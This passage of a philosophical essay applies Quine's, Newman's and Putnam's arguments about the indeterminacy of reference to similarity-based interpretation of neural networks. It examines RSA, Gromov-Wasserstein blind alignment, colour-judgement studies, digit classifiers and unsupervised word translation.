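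Another objection is that the argument also applies to our own language. An English speaker's "rabbit" could equally well refer to the complements of rabbits, yet it seems absurd to say that we don't know what we are talking about. Quine replies in "Ontological Relativity" that questions about reference make sense only relative to a background language. We can also ask what the terms of that language refer to, but in practice we stop by taking our own words at face value. There is then no further question about whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits.

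This reply is consistent, but it won't satisfy someone who believes that reference is determinate. The sentence "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" is true on both the ordinary reading and the reading with complements, provided that "refers" is reinterpreted along with the other words, so it gives no reason to prefer either reading. People who take words at face value can talk about reference without saying what connects a word to its object.

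*The Structuralist Criterion of Ontological Commitment in Quine's Mature Philosophy* argues that the proxy-function argument implies that most sentences of our overall theory are false or have no truth value, not that we may choose freely among domains with the same structure. For example, a sentence about "the rabbit" presupposes that the phrase refers to exactly one object, but structure alone does not determine which object that is. Quine could answer that the phrase does refer to exactly one object on each reading, and that the sentence has the same truth value on every reading. This answer works if that agreement is enough for truth, but not if one reading must be uniquely correct.

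### Quine's own similarity space

In *Word and Object*, Quine argues that a child could not learn "Red" without already sensing some stimulations as more alike than others. Otherwise a dozen lessons with red things would no more prepare the child to say "Red" to a thirteenth red thing than to a blue one. He calls this prior arrangement of stimulations a quality space and explains how to measure distances in it. Suppose adults reward "Red" for crimson and discourage it for yellow. If the child then says "Red" to pink but not to orange, crimson is closer to pink than to orange in the child's space. The child's hesitations give further clues about these distances.

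Quine also anticipated some difficulties that researchers now meet with dissimilarity matrices. The tests might change the space they are meant to measure. No chain of tiny differences leads from sounds to colours, so each sense needs its own space. Even within vision, one distance may not be enough. A child learning "Ball" may treat a red ball and a green ball as closer to each other than to a red kerchief, but when learning "Red" the child groups the red ball with the kerchief. Quine concluded that we may need different distances for different "respects". The shape network and the texture network likewise measure similarity in different respects.

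Quine accepted that similarity structure is real, measurable and necessary for learning language. But he denied that it bears on the puzzle about "gavagai", writing that "the inscrutability lies not in resemblance, but in the anatomy of sentences". The way an animal generalises from its training shows which stimulations it treats as alike, but not whether two similar glimpses are of one rabbit, two parts of a rabbit or two stages of one.

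The same point applies to a neural network. Suppose a researcher shows a network photographs of a rabbit, a dog and a bicycle and computes the dissimilarity matrix of its states. Another researcher then relabels the rows "rabbit stage", "dog stage" and "bicycle stage". Each photograph shows both the thing and a stage of it, so the numbers in the matrix stay the same, and no further photograph would fit one set of labels better than the other.

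Quine also argued that evidence from the brain would not make a translation objectively correct. He was willing to grant that someone fluent in two languages might have a single neural condition that corresponds to a sentence in one language and its translation in the other. In his view, this would show only that the person carries a translation manual in their nerves, and another bilingual who speaks both languages in just the same way could carry a conflicting one.

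Quine expected people to differ internally. He compared speakers of a language to bushes that a gardener has trimmed into identical elephants, with different twigs and branches inside. A person who is colour-blind between red and green may apply "red" to nearly the same things as other people by relying on brightness, shape and setting. That person's similarity structure would differ from other people's even though they used the word alike. The broad convergence that Huh and colleagues reported among neural networks suggests that internal structures may vary less than Quine supposed, at least for coarse categories. Less variation would make translation easier in practice but would not affect the proof about proxies.

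### From sentences to distances

Whether the proxy-function argument applies to neural similarity depends on how far the two kinds of structure resemble each other.

| | Quine's structure | Dissimilarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Sentences | Internal states, one for each item |
| Relations | Implication and support | Graded distances |
| Truth values | Every sentence in the proof has one | None |
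| Tie to the world | Stimulation, at the observation sentences | The researcher's item pairing, or nothing in blind alignment |
| Coverage | All dispositions to speak | The items that the researcher chose |

Quine starts from the idea that evidence attaches to whole sentences. A researcher who gives each state its own row and pairs it with an object is treating the state like a word, but a state that occurs whenever the network sees a rabbit may be closer to the one-word sentence "Rabbit". Similarities among such states show how the network groups its inputs, and Quine regarded facts of this kind about people as objective. He mentions islanders who reportedly call pelicans their half-brothers. If they have a short sentence that they accept in the presence of either a pelican or a half-brother, that is a real difference from English, however a linguist translates the words inside it. To show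 what the network's states refer to, we would need evidence that it combines them in ways that identify objects and attribute properties to them, and a matrix of distances contains no such evidence.

Truth values are less of an obstacle to the comparison. A matrix has none, but statements such as "K is 10 kilometres from L" do, and so do statements that K is closer to L than to M. A proxy function works for these as it does for "chases". In the example of the four towns, reversing the pairing lowered the correlation from 1.0 to 0.26. Now let each town have a proxy at the other end of the list, so that N stands in for K, M for L, L for M and K for N. Define the "proxy distance" between two proxies as the distance in kilometres between the towns they replace:

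d′(f(x), f(y)) = d(x, y).

Under this definition, N and M are at proxy distance 10 because K and L are 10 kilometres apart. The reversed pairing now scores 1.0, so it makes no difference that distances are graded.

The reversed pairing fails in an ordinary study because the researcher measures distance along the road, not proxy distance, just as the permuted names failed when "chases" kept its ordinary meaning. Similarity studies avoid the full force of the proxy argument because they hold the outside relation fixed while varying the pairing. The researcher fixes that relation by choosing kilometres or the colour space CIELAB, and in Quine's terms is then taking the home language at face value. A critic of Quine would say that the relation is fixed because physical distance is a real relation in its own right. On either view, the structure of the internal states does not fix the relation.

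The cases also differ in their ties to the world. Quine's linguist knows which stimulations prompt "Gavagai" but still cannot determine what it refers to. Ordinary RSA has similar evidence in its item pairing, but blind alignment has none, so it is in a weaker position than the linguist. If the towns were evenly spaced, blind alignment could not tell K from N, but a linguist who could observe which town prompted which response could do so immediately.

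Finally, Quine's argument assumes complete evidence. A study with 18 colour words or 92 pictures might leave reference open only because it is small, and adding items might exclude some of the alternatives. Proxy functions, by contrast, would leave it open even if the evidence covered every possible sentence. A failed match in one study therefore does not support Quine, and a very good match does not refute him.

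### Two readings of his structuralism

Quine's remark that structure matters and objects do not can seem to support measuring meaning by similarity. If only structure matters, then two networks with the same structure would share everything that matters, and so would a network and a domain of colours with the same structure. On this reading, a high similarity score directly measures sameness of meaning, and there is no further question of which colour a state refers to.

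The same argument also supports the opposite conclusion. If every sentence in a theory can keep its truth value while all the objects change, then structure does not single out the objects. A dissimilarity matrix records much less than a whole theory, so it is even less likely to do so. Structure alone would then not support line 3 of the argument from similarity to reference, that each state refers to the item its pairing assigns.

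Quine's texts favour the second reading. He says a theory must preserve the logical connections between sentences and the ties between those sentences and stimulation, and he never replaces this structure with resemblance. The ties to stimulation are essential. Suppose two speakers have sentences with exactly the same logical relations, but one says "Rabbit" when rabbits appear and the other says it when dogs appear. Each would reject what the other says about the animal in front of them. On Quine's account, the two differ in meaning, even though they would be identical on a measure of internal relations alone.

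Quine also holds that better measurement could not remove inscrutability. On his view, a researcher who labels a state "rabbit" is translating it into English, and the translation can be better or worse at predicting when the state occurs and what the network does next. If "rabbit stage" would predict these equally well, he thinks there is no further fact about which label is correct. Philosophers have since applied the thesis to connectionist networks, where it is especially relevant because internal similarity is used to compare meanings. To reject it, they must show either that something besides the truth of sentences and their ties to stimulation connects a state to one object, or that some structures are rich enough to exclude every rival interpretation.

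## Newman's and Putnam's arguments that structure underdetermines reference

Quine's argument in *Word and Object* covers a whole language, including the ties between its sentences and what people see. An older and simpler argument is about bare structure. The mathematician Max Newman argued in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that if we say only that some things have a certain structure, we say little more than how many of them there are. He was criticizing Bertrand Russell's theory of what physics can discover, but his proof needs only small changes to apply to a dissimilarity matrix.

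### Newman's objection to Russell

Russell held in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that people perceive only their own experiences and infer the rest of the world from them. He thought this inference could recover only structure. When someone hears notes of different pitch, for example, the physical causes of the notes must also form a series in some respect, but nobody knows what that respect is like in itself. Newman compares this kind of knowledge to what one could tell a blind person about a picture.

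Newman defines sameness of structure as an isomorphism. His objection depends on the point that structure always belongs to a set together with a relation. Dots on paper, for example, have no structure until lines connect some of them.

1. According to Russell, all we know about the unperceived world is that some relation R among its parts has a structure W.
2. We know nothing else about R, or we would know something besides structure.
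3. In Russell's own logic, any list of pairs defines a relation.
4. Take any collection with the right number of members, assign each member to a position in W, and list the pairs whose positions are related. This list is a relation with structure W.
5. Russell's claim is therefore true of every collection of the right size, and it tells us only how many parts the world has.

Russell's defenders can try to block step 3 by counting only "real" relations and excluding "fictitious" ones, which are defined only by listing the things they relate. Newman replies with an example of four events. If Russell already knows one structure among them, he can use their positions in it to name them a, α, β and γ. Suppose we want a relation that links a to each of the other three and links no other pair. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is such a relation, because a is Latin and the others are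 Greek. It holds because of this fact about the letters, so it isn't a mere list. A similar method works for any number of events and any structure.

The relation is obviously trivial, so the defender must say that R is "important". Russell had used this word to explain why physicists read geometry as a theory of physical space when it is equally true of sets of numbers. But in Russell's case, the physical interpretation involves our perceptions and the others do not. If all we know about the candidate relations is which events they link, we have no way to rank them by importance.

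Newman concludes that Russell must allow direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as the nearness of two events in space and time. Saying that the world has structure W with respect to nearness is a substantial claim. But allowing such knowledge gives up the doctrine that we know only structure, and Newman points out that critics could then ask why we should not know other qualities directly too. Russell answered in a letter of 24 April 1928. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the letter's text lacks a crucial "not", so how Russell saw the objection is disputed.

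### The proof for a similarity matrix

The four states at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7, which earlier matched four towns, will match anything. Take a teaspoon, a hat, a lamp and a jigsaw puzzle, and assign them to A, B, C and D in any order. Call the assignment f, and define the distance between two objects by copying the matrix, just as the proxy distance copied the distances among the towns:

d\*(f(x), f(y)) = d(x, y).

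If we pair the objects with the states in the order given, the teaspoon is at distance 1 from the hat and 7 from the jigsaw. Like the original distances, these form a metric: they are zero only between a thing and itself, they are the same in both directions, and no detour is shorter than the direct route. The two distance matrices are identical, so Spearman's correlation is 1.0 and the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is 0.

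The proof works for any number of states. Given n states and at least n objects, we can assign a different object to each state and copy the states' distance matrix onto the chosen objects. "Some distance on these objects matches the states" is therefore true whenever there are enough objects. In the four-state example, it would still be true if the states were at 0, 7, 3 and 1, so the perfect score gives no information about the objects or the states. All 24 assignments of the objects to the states succeed, each with its own copied distance.

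Newman's trick with the alphabets answers the objection that d\* is only a table of numbers and not a relation among household objects. If the teaspoon has a paper label reading 0, the hat 1, the lamp 3 and the jigsaw 7, the difference between two objects' labels is a real relation that depends on ink and paper, and it produces exactly the same matrix.

*Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* proposes that, other things being equal, a construct generated from an earlier theory is inferior to that theory. This criterion would let us exclude the labels without calling them unimportant. Whoever wrote the labels had to read the matrix first, so the match between the two is not a discovery. The rule is sensible for copies, but a researcher can also find a match by searching, without copying anything.

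Such a search is easy with few items. Suppose four objects differ in some quantity such as weight, with values drawn uniformly at random. The chance that some pairing of the objects with the four states gives a Spearman correlation of 1.0 is one in four. A researcher who tried four unrelated quantities, such as weight, price, age and height, would have a 68% chance of finding at least one perfect correlation. If the pairing were fixed in advance, the chance for each quantity would be only one in 96.

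### Towns and dates

Some domains match even though nobody copied or searched for anything. The table adds four historical events to the towns and the household objects.

| State | Position | Household object | Town | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Teaspoon, labelled 0 | K, at km 0 | Paris Exposition, 1900 |
| B | 1 | Hat, labelled 1 | L, at km 10 | Return of Halley's Comet, 1910 |
| C | 3 | Lamp, labelled 3 | M, at km 30 | Discovery of Pluto, 1930 |
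| D | 7 | Jigsaw, labelled 7 | N, at km 70 | Flight of Apollo 13, 1970 |

The states match these dates as perfectly as they match the towns. Elapsed time is as real a relation as distance along a road, and the dates would have been the same even if nobody had built the network.

The matrix determines a unique partner for A within each domain, town K in one and the Paris Exposition in the other, but it does not determine which of the two A stands for. The case of evenly spaced towns is different because their symmetry leaves the pairing ambiguous even within a single domain.

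More data would break this tie unless the coincidence continued. If the network had a fifth state at 12, the tie would hold only if the next town were at kilometre 120 and the next event fell in 2020. But suppose the states stand for places along the road, with or without towns, or for moments, with or without events. Then any arrangement of points on a line matches both some set of places and some set of moments, however many states there are. Physical quantities that vary along a single scale often tie in this way. Cowley and colleagues' water words, whose arrangement partly matched that of thermometer readings, are a less exact case from a real language model.

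### Putnam's two arguments

Hilary Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, applied similar reasoning to science as a whole. He argued against metaphysical realists, who believe that a theory could pass every test people could ever devise and still be false. Putnam asked how the theory's words would have to connect to the world for that to be possible. He began his model-theoretic argument by supposing that scientists have reached an ideal theory.

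1. The theory is consistent, agrees with every observation, and is as simple and elegant as anyone could wish.
2. By a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, every consistent theory of the kind Putnam considers has a model, meaning a set of objects and an interpretation of the theory's terms on which all its sentences are true.
3. Wherever the model has a stand-in for something observable, put the real thing in its place. Words such as "red" and "touches" now apply to the right observable things.
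4. The resulting interpretation satisfies everything that observation and theory require, and nothing else seems able to disqualify it. On this interpretation the theory is true.

If that is all it takes for an interpretation to be the intended one, an ideal theory cannot be false. Van Fraassen (1997) quotes an earlier version of Putnam's argument at length in *Putnam's Paradox*. In that version, Putnam chooses a model with as many members as the world has pieces, assigns each member to a piece, and uses the assignment to define relations among the pieces. Newman's proof uses the same copying step. David Lewis (1984), in a paper also called *Putnam's Paradox*, credits Newman with anticipating the argument except for some mathematical detail, and calls the logic it needs "pretty trivial". A consistent theory has some model, and any world with enough things in it can supply a copy of that model.

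Putnam's other argument permutes objects, as Quine's proxy functions do. As a result, "cat" applies to "cats\*", which might just be cherries, rather than to cats, according to a PhilPapers page on the model-theoretic argument. Putnam works through the example in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), where he gives "cat" and "mat" new referents that depend on the situation and leaves "on" unchanged.

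| Situation | "Cat" now applies to | "Mat" now applies to | "A cat is on a mat", on both readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some cat is on a mat, and some cherry is on a tree | Cherries | Trees | True |
| Some cat is on a mat, and no cherry is on a tree | Cats | Mats | True |
| No cat is on a mat | Cherries | Quarks | False |

The two readings make the sentence true in the same possible situations. So even if we knew what the world would have to be like for the sentence to be true, we would not know whether "cat" refers to cats or to cherries. In *The Inscrutability of Reference*, Robert Williams (2005) gives the example of a theory of meaning on which no fact settles whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney. He thinks this problem arises for accounts that derive the reference of words from the best overall interpretation of a language, but not for every account.

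Putnam also discusses internal states directly. Many cognitive psychologists at the time thought of the brain as a computer that describes the world in its own language, "mentalese". Putnam observes that a program for using mentalese deals only with what is inside the computer. He asks what makes a mentalese predicate apply to cats rather than to something else if understanding mentalese consists in running that program. The same question arises for a neural network if all we have are the relations among its states.

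### The reply that a constraint is "just more theory"

Putnam argues that we cannot exclude cherries by pointing out that cats, and not cherries, cause people to say "cat". He calls this "just adding more theory", because the added sentence, such as "'Cat' refers to the things that cause people to say 'cat'", can be reinterpreted like the rest. If the permutation gives each cat a cherry as its stand-in and leaves utterances alone, "causes" can be read as a relation that a cherry bears to an utterance whenever the cat it stands in for caused that utterance. The added sentence is true on this reading too, so it does not exclude cherries. For Putnam, it could do so only if something had already attached the word "causes" to one definite relation.

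Lewis answers that Putnam has confused stating a constraint with satisfying it. If reference depends on causation, an interpretation is correct only if the things it assigns to words actually cause people to use those words. An interpretation that makes a sentence about causation true only by giving "causes" a different meaning fails this constraint. The constraint would apply even if nobody had stated it, just as people digested food before anyone had a theory of digestion.

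A sceptic can keep asking what the words in Lewis's answer refer to. Lewis admits that he would lose a debate under those rules, since every answer uses more words, but he denies that this would make his answer false. The constraint he describes could be what gives his description its meaning. This seems right, and Horsten (2010), in *Having an interpretation*, reports that most philosophers have come to reject the "just more theory" move. However, Lewis has shown only that a constraint could work without being stated. Someone who wants to know what a word or an internal state refers to must still say which constraint it is and give evidence for it.

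Putnam still held that we can refer to cats. He thought the mistake was to imagine a language whose use is completely settled but which still lacks an interpretation. On his view, understanding a language is knowing how to use and verify its sentences. A reading that swaps cats and dogs is then wrong simply because we do not intend "cat" to refer to dogs. But this solution relies on speakers who understand their own words, and it is far from clear that a vision model understands anything in this sense.

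### Natural properties

Lewis thinks the missing constraint may lie in the referents themselves. Most of the classes one could define are arbitrary collections, and only a few group things that are objectively alike. His example is an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Lewis can refer to this object by listing its parts, but it is a poor candidate for the referent of an ordinary word.

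Lewis ranks properties by how natural they are. The basic properties of physics, such as mass and charge, rank highest, and other properties rank lower the longer their definitions in those terms would have to be. Cats need a very long definition, but the situation-dependent mixture of cats and cherries needs a longer one. The correct interpretation best balances making our theory true with choosing natural referents, so an ideal theory can be false if only unnatural referents would make it true. Lewis took the basic idea from G. H. Merrill, who had recommended it to realists but was not a realist. Sud writes in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* that Wolfgang Schwarz has argued persuasively that Lewis never fully endorsed this theory of reference and offered it only to people who accept some of Putnam's assumptions.

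Naturalness gives a good reason to exclude the household objects, because the copied distance d\* has no definition shorter than the matrix itself, whereas distance along a road is close to a basic physical quantity. But naturalness does not help us choose between towns and dates, because length and duration are about equally natural. Lewis notes a similar limit in Quine's example, where rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all.

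In the study of colour words, naturalness might even favour the wrong relation. Wavelength is a simple physical quantity, while distance in CIELAB depends on how human eyes respond to light. A rule based only on naturalness would select wavelength, although it is a poor guide to how alike colours look. Lewis can reply that CIELAB fits the states better and that fit counts too. That is reasonable, but the result then depends on how much weight each consideration gets, which Lewis admits is vague.

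Sud raises a more general problem, arguing that appealing to natural properties does not rule out reinterpretations of logical words such as "everything". On a slightly stronger assumption, he adds, predicates such as "cat" also remain radically indeterminate. He thinks this can be prevented only if some meanings for logical words are also more natural than others. A dissimilarity matrix contains no logical words, so Sud's result does not directly affect the matrix, but the result does weaken the case for naturalness as a complete theory of reference.

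### Van Fraassen's dissolution

Van Fraassen thinks Putnam's argument can be answered without new metaphysics, because the paradox arises only when we treat our own language as if it were foreign. Putnam tells the reader to "pick" a model and "map" it onto the world. The mathematics proves that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone can pick one out. Van Fraassen compares this to choosing a North Pole on a perfect geometric sphere. There are infinitely many ways to assign coordinates, but no point differs from the others, so nobody can single one out as the pole. We can do so on the Earth because we have other ways to identify the place.

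Applied to a theory in our own language, this leads to a dilemma. If we cannot describe the things in the world, we cannot specify a mapping from our words to them. If we can describe them, we can also tell right mappings from wrong ones, since any mapping that does not assign cats to "cat" is wrong. Every interpretation that makes the ideal theory true may then be wrong, in which case the theory is false.

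Van Fraassen illustrates this with a language whose only descriptive word is "water". His example is the theory, stated in this language, that infinitely many things are water and infinitely many are not. If there are only finitely many samples of water, the theory is false, even though it is true on many other readings of "water". Putnam can call it true only by assuming that nothing has already fixed what "water" refers to.

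Horsten accepts much of this but thinks it leaves something out. An English speaker cannot coherently deny that "blue" denotes blue things, and van Fraassen thinks no further philosophical question about its reference remains. Horsten points out that we can still ask how a child, or a whole society, gave such words their reference. Children use words that refer long before they can describe any mapping from words to things. Horsten expects the answer to lie in social practices such as pointing and passing on names, not in a metaphysics of natural properties.

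Even if this dissolution of Putnam's problem works for English, it does not extend to neural networks. Van Fraassen says that it works only for a language we already use, and that anthropologists with recordings of an unknown language would still face the problem. Researchers are in the same position with a network's internal states, because they do not use those states to speak or think. They can say without argument that "violet" refers to violet, because it is their own word. They can also specify as many mappings as they like between the network's states and colours, but being able to describe a mapping does not make it the right one.

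### Fixing the relation before the comparison

Newman's proof depends on the freedom to choose the outside relation after seeing the structure. He says himself that the only important statements about structure concern "a given, definite, relation". In similarity studies, a match therefore has empirical force only if the researcher fixes the outside distance before comparing it with the internal states.

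CIELAB passes this test because the International Commission on Illumination adopted it in 1976, more than 40 years before Abdou and colleagues compared it with language models. The distance between red and violet in this space did not depend on anything in BERT, so the correlation could have been zero or negative. The modest match they found is therefore a discovery about the model, unlike the perfect 1.0 for the teaspoon and the hat.

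Researchers often have a degree of freedom between these extremes. They may try several layers and distance measures and report the best match, or reweight a model's features until its geometry fits a brain. With enough adjustable weights, such a fit comes close to copying the matrix. Researchers can allow for this by repeating the entire search with shuffled labels, as Gröger and colleagues did, or by testing the fitted relation on new items. A copied distance fails the second test because it has no entries for new items. If someone adds a button to the household objects, d\* does not predict where its state should lie. Distance along the road, however, predicts that the state for a fifth town at kilometre 90 should lie at 9.

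These precautions remove Newman's triviality, but they don't determine the domain. One researcher could fix distance along the road in advance, and another could fix elapsed time. Both would find a perfect match, and both results would be sound, since either test might have failed. The colour study involved a similar choice, because the researchers could also have fixed a distance based on how people use colour words in text. A model trained on text may well match that distance more closely than it matches CIELAB.

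In the original example, an obvious reason to prefer the towns to the dates is that the experimenter produced the states by showing photographs of the towns to the network. But this is a fact about what caused the states, and neither matrix includes it.

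## When structure alone yields a unique match

Suppose a researcher has settled both matters Newman's argument leaves open, taking the four towns as the outside domain and distance along the road as the outside relation. If nobody recorded which town produced which state, the researcher can match states to towns only by comparing the two tables of distances. The tables may allow one perfect pairing or several, depending on how symmetrical they are.

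### Counting the perfect pairings

An automorphism is a rearrangement of a set's members that leaves every relation among them unchanged. Leaving every member in place counts as an automorphism, so every set has at least one. States A, B, C and D, at 0, 1, 2 and 3, have one more, which exchanges A with D and B with C.

If a perfect pairing of states with towns exists, there are as many perfect pairings as there are automorphisms of the states. To prove this, let d be the distance between states, e the distance between towns, and f a perfect pairing. Then e(f(x), f(y)) = d(x, y) for all states x and y.

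1. Take any automorphism a. Reshuffle the states with a, then apply f. The distance between the towns that x and y now receive is e(f(a(x)), f(a(y))) = d(a(x), a(y)) = d(x, y), so this pairing is perfect too.
2. Take any perfect pairing g. Go from each state to a town by g, then back to a state by f in reverse. Both steps preserve distances, so the round trip is an automorphism. If g differs from f anywhere, the round trip moves at least one state.

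The pairing is therefore unique exactly when the only automorphism is the one that leaves every state in place. With four states, anywhere from one to all 24 possible pairings can be perfect.

| Layout of the four states | Perfect pairings with towns in the same layout |
|---|---|
| On a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7 | 1 |
| On a line at 0, 1, 2 and 4 | 1 |
| On a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |
| At the corners of a square | 8 |
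| All equally far from each other | 24 |

When states A, B, C and D lie at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line, all six distances between them differ. An automorphism must then map each pair of states to itself. A is the only state in both AB and AC, so it must map to itself, and the same reasoning applies to the other three. But distances can repeat without creating a symmetry. If the states lie at 0, 1, 2 and 4, the distances AB and BC are both 1, but reversing the row would require a state at 3, where there is none.

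Suppose four internal states lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and four towns lie at kilometres 0, 10, 20 and 30 along a road. Pairing them in order and pairing them in reverse both give an RSA score of 1.0, and no structure-only measure can favour either pairing, however precise the data. The ambiguity can also be partial. With five evenly spaced states and towns, reversal leaves the middle pair unchanged, so structure determines the middle state's partner but leaves the other four uncertain.

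Uniqueness also depends on which relations the researcher records. If the table for the states at 0, 1, 3 and 7 listed only which states are next to each other, reversing their order would preserve every listed relation, so any match would also work in reverse. Adding relations can remove automorphisms but never create them. This is the main reason to expect that a structure with many items and many kinds of relation will fit another in only one way.

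### Near-symmetry and noise

Measured distances are almost never exactly equal, so measured structures rarely have an exact symmetry. But a near-symmetry can still produce the wrong match. Suppose the towns lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3.2, in tens of kilometres, and the states lie at the same values on their own scale. Only one pairing matches every distance. If a measurement error puts the second state at 1.3 instead of 1, the reversed pairing becomes the best fit, even though the error is less than a tenth of the row's length. The squared differences between the two sets of distances then add up to 0.27 for the correct pairing and 0.19 for the reversed one.

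The layout at 0, 1, 3 and 7 is more robust, because B would have to be misplaced by 1, a seventh of the row's length, before any other pairing fitted equally well. In practice, the reliability of a match depends on how much better the best pairing fits than the others, relative to the size of the errors.

A single best pairing is weak evidence on its own, because noise can produce one. Two noisy measurements of an evenly spaced row will almost always have one best pairing, and about half the time that pairing will be reversed. Repeating the measurements can reveal this, since a pairing that was best only because of noise will often not be best in new data.

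### The inverted spectrum

Philosophers have long discussed a possible automorphism of colour experience. John Locke imagined two people whose colour experiences are systematically swapped. As Allen explains in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, a tomato looks to one of them the way fresh grass looks to the other, and vice versa, though both call tomatoes "red" and grass "green". If the swap preserved every similarity among colours, nothing either person said about which colours are alike would reveal it. Six hues evenly spaced on a circle would allow many such swaps, because that arrangement has 12 automorphisms.

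Structuralists about experience hold that each colour experience is what it is because of its relations to other experiences. They can reply that real colour space is asymmetrical. On an ordinary computer screen, the strongest yellow has a lightness of about 97 on CIELAB's scale from 0 to 100, and the strongest blue about 32. Someone who saw that blue wherever others see that yellow would judge lemons to be closer to black than to white, which would reveal the difference. Swapping the hues while keeping lightness fixed would not hide the difference, because no very light blue is as vivid as the strongest yellow. The reply depends on counting lightness and vividness among the relations, because a circle of hues alone is much closer to symmetrical.

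Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, tested whether people's colour judgements are asymmetric enough to be aligned without colour labels. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of them probably red-green colour-blind, to rate how different the two colours in a pair looked, with pairs drawn from a set of 93 colours. They then took two separate groups of 128 people with typical vision, estimated a dissimilarity matrix for each group, and searched from 200 different starting points for the pairing of colours with the smallest Gromov-Wasserstein distance.

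On average over 20 such draws, the search ranked the correct colour first for 51% of the colours and in the top five for 94%. Guessing would give 1.1% and 5.4%. If the judgements had exact mirror symmetry, about half of the draws should have produced the mirror image, in which few colours would match themselves. Every draw scored well above chance, which supports the structuralist's claim that the space is asymmetrical.

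However, the experiment could not have detected one person with an inverted spectrum. Each participant rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so Kawakita and colleagues had to pool the ratings of many people, and averaging would hide a single unusual person. They estimate that comparing individuals reliably would take more than 4,000 ratings from each.

A report in *New Scientist* called the study the strongest evidence yet that people have the same colour experiences. Kawakita and colleagues are more cautious, treating a structural match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. Allen objects to the stronger conclusion because two people might differ in all their colour experiences while the structure stayed the same. An asymmetrical colour space rules out a swap within one set of experiences, such as red for green, but it doesn't answer Allen's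 objection. It doesn't rule out a wholly different set of experiences with the same asymmetrical structure, just as four dates can have the same spacing as four towns.

### High correlations without a match

Blind alignment is a much harder test than correlation, as the results from colour-blind participants show. Two groups of colour-blind people matched each other as well as two groups with typical vision did, at 57%. Between a typical and a colour-blind group, the rate fell to 3.8%. In one such pair, the two matrices had a Pearson correlation of 0.66, which many researchers would report as a success, yet the search matched only one colour in 93. Reds and greens lie close together in the colour-blind group's space, and this local difference was probably enough to make the search fail.

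Kawakita's group had already used the method on language models, in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023). They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the differences between the same 93 colours, giving each colour as a hex code, the string that specifies a colour on web pages. They had no access to GPT-4's internal states, so they could compare only its ratings. They also computed distances in CIELAB and in RGB, the red, green and blue values that a screen uses. The table compares each set of distances with the judgements of people with typical colour vision.

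| Compared with typical judgements | Spearman correlation | Colours matched blindly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

CIELAB correlates with people's judgements nearly as well as GPT-4 does, but its blind match is close to chance. With 93 colours there are 4,278 distances, so agreement about which colours are broadly alike is enough for a high correlation. A blind match also requires distinguishing each colour from its nearest neighbours. Kawakita and colleagues simulated pairs of matrices that all correlated at about 0.7, and the share of items matched correctly ranged from nearly all to no more than chance.

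GPT-4's 91% comes from a comparison with the pooled ratings of all 426 participants. The 51% for two groups of people comes from groups of only 128 members each, so their matrices were noisier. GPT-4's higher figure therefore does not show that it is more typical than people are.

The CIELAB result also bears on the colour study by Abdou and colleagues, which treats CIELAB as approximating people's colour judgements. Even those judgements do not contain enough of CIELAB's detailed structure for a blind search to recover the pairing, and a language model could hardly do better. The study therefore relied on its labels for a pairing that structure alone could not have supplied.

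### Why standard training made digits harder to match

In Lässig's experiments with digit classifiers, structure alone was enough to identify every output neuron in networks trained with dropout, but only 38% in networks with standard training. The true ordering fitted the reference table far better than any other in dropout networks, while many wrong orderings fitted almost as well in standard ones. Dropout networks could also be matched across designs, for example when the reference came from networks with two hidden layers and the test network had one.

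Lässig describes the contrast as a difference in ambiguity, defined as H(I | R), the uncertainty in bits about the interpretation I given the relations R. Two neurons have only one cosine between them, so swapping them is an automorphism. One bit of uncertainty remains, and Lässig found that the method is right half the time.

Symmetry does not explain the 38%. The 45 cosines among ten neurons in a trained network are almost certain to differ from one another, so the only automorphism of a standard network leaves every neuron in place. Untrained networks with random weights also lack symmetry, but Lässig's method identified only 12% of their neurons, about as many as guessing would, because their structures have nothing in common with the reference. For blind alignment to succeed, a structure must lack symmetry and recur in the second system. Dropout seems to have made the networks' structures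 more consistent from one training run to the next.

Standard and dropout networks recognised digits about equally well. If the relations among output neurons determined which digit each neuron stands for, most neurons in the standard networks would have no definite referent, even though the networks used them just as successfully. It is more plausible that the neurons stand for digits in both kinds of network and that dropout made them easier to match.

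A second experiment concerned the 784 input neurons, each of which receives one pixel of a 28-by-28 image. Trying every ordering was impossible, so Lässig trained a decoder on networks with known pixel positions. The decoder then predicted how far a pixel lies from the centre of the image, using the relations among input neurons in a new network. For standard networks, the predictions accounted for 84% of the variance. Predicting distance from the centre made the task easier, because a square grid has eight automorphisms, all rotations or reflections, and none of them changes that distance. The decoder could therefore score perfectly without distinguishing the top left corner from the bottom right.

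### Translating words and texts without a dictionary

Machine translation provided the first widely known examples of blind alignment. If engineers learn one set of word vectors from English text and another from Spanish, words with the same meaning tend to have similar neighbours in the two sets. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2018), Alexis Conneau and colleagues used this similarity to align pairs of languages without a dictionary. The method worked well for English and Spanish. That year, Anders Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić reported that it failed almost completely between English and Finnish or Estonian. They also reported that alignment was much more reliable when it started from words spelled the same in both languages.

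The structures of distant languages may differ too much for a blind match, or a match may exist that the search fails to find. Some successful matches also relied on more than geometry. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, note that word translation typically relied on overlapping vocabularies. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, writes that many methods also used word frequencies and other word statistics to find their first pairs.

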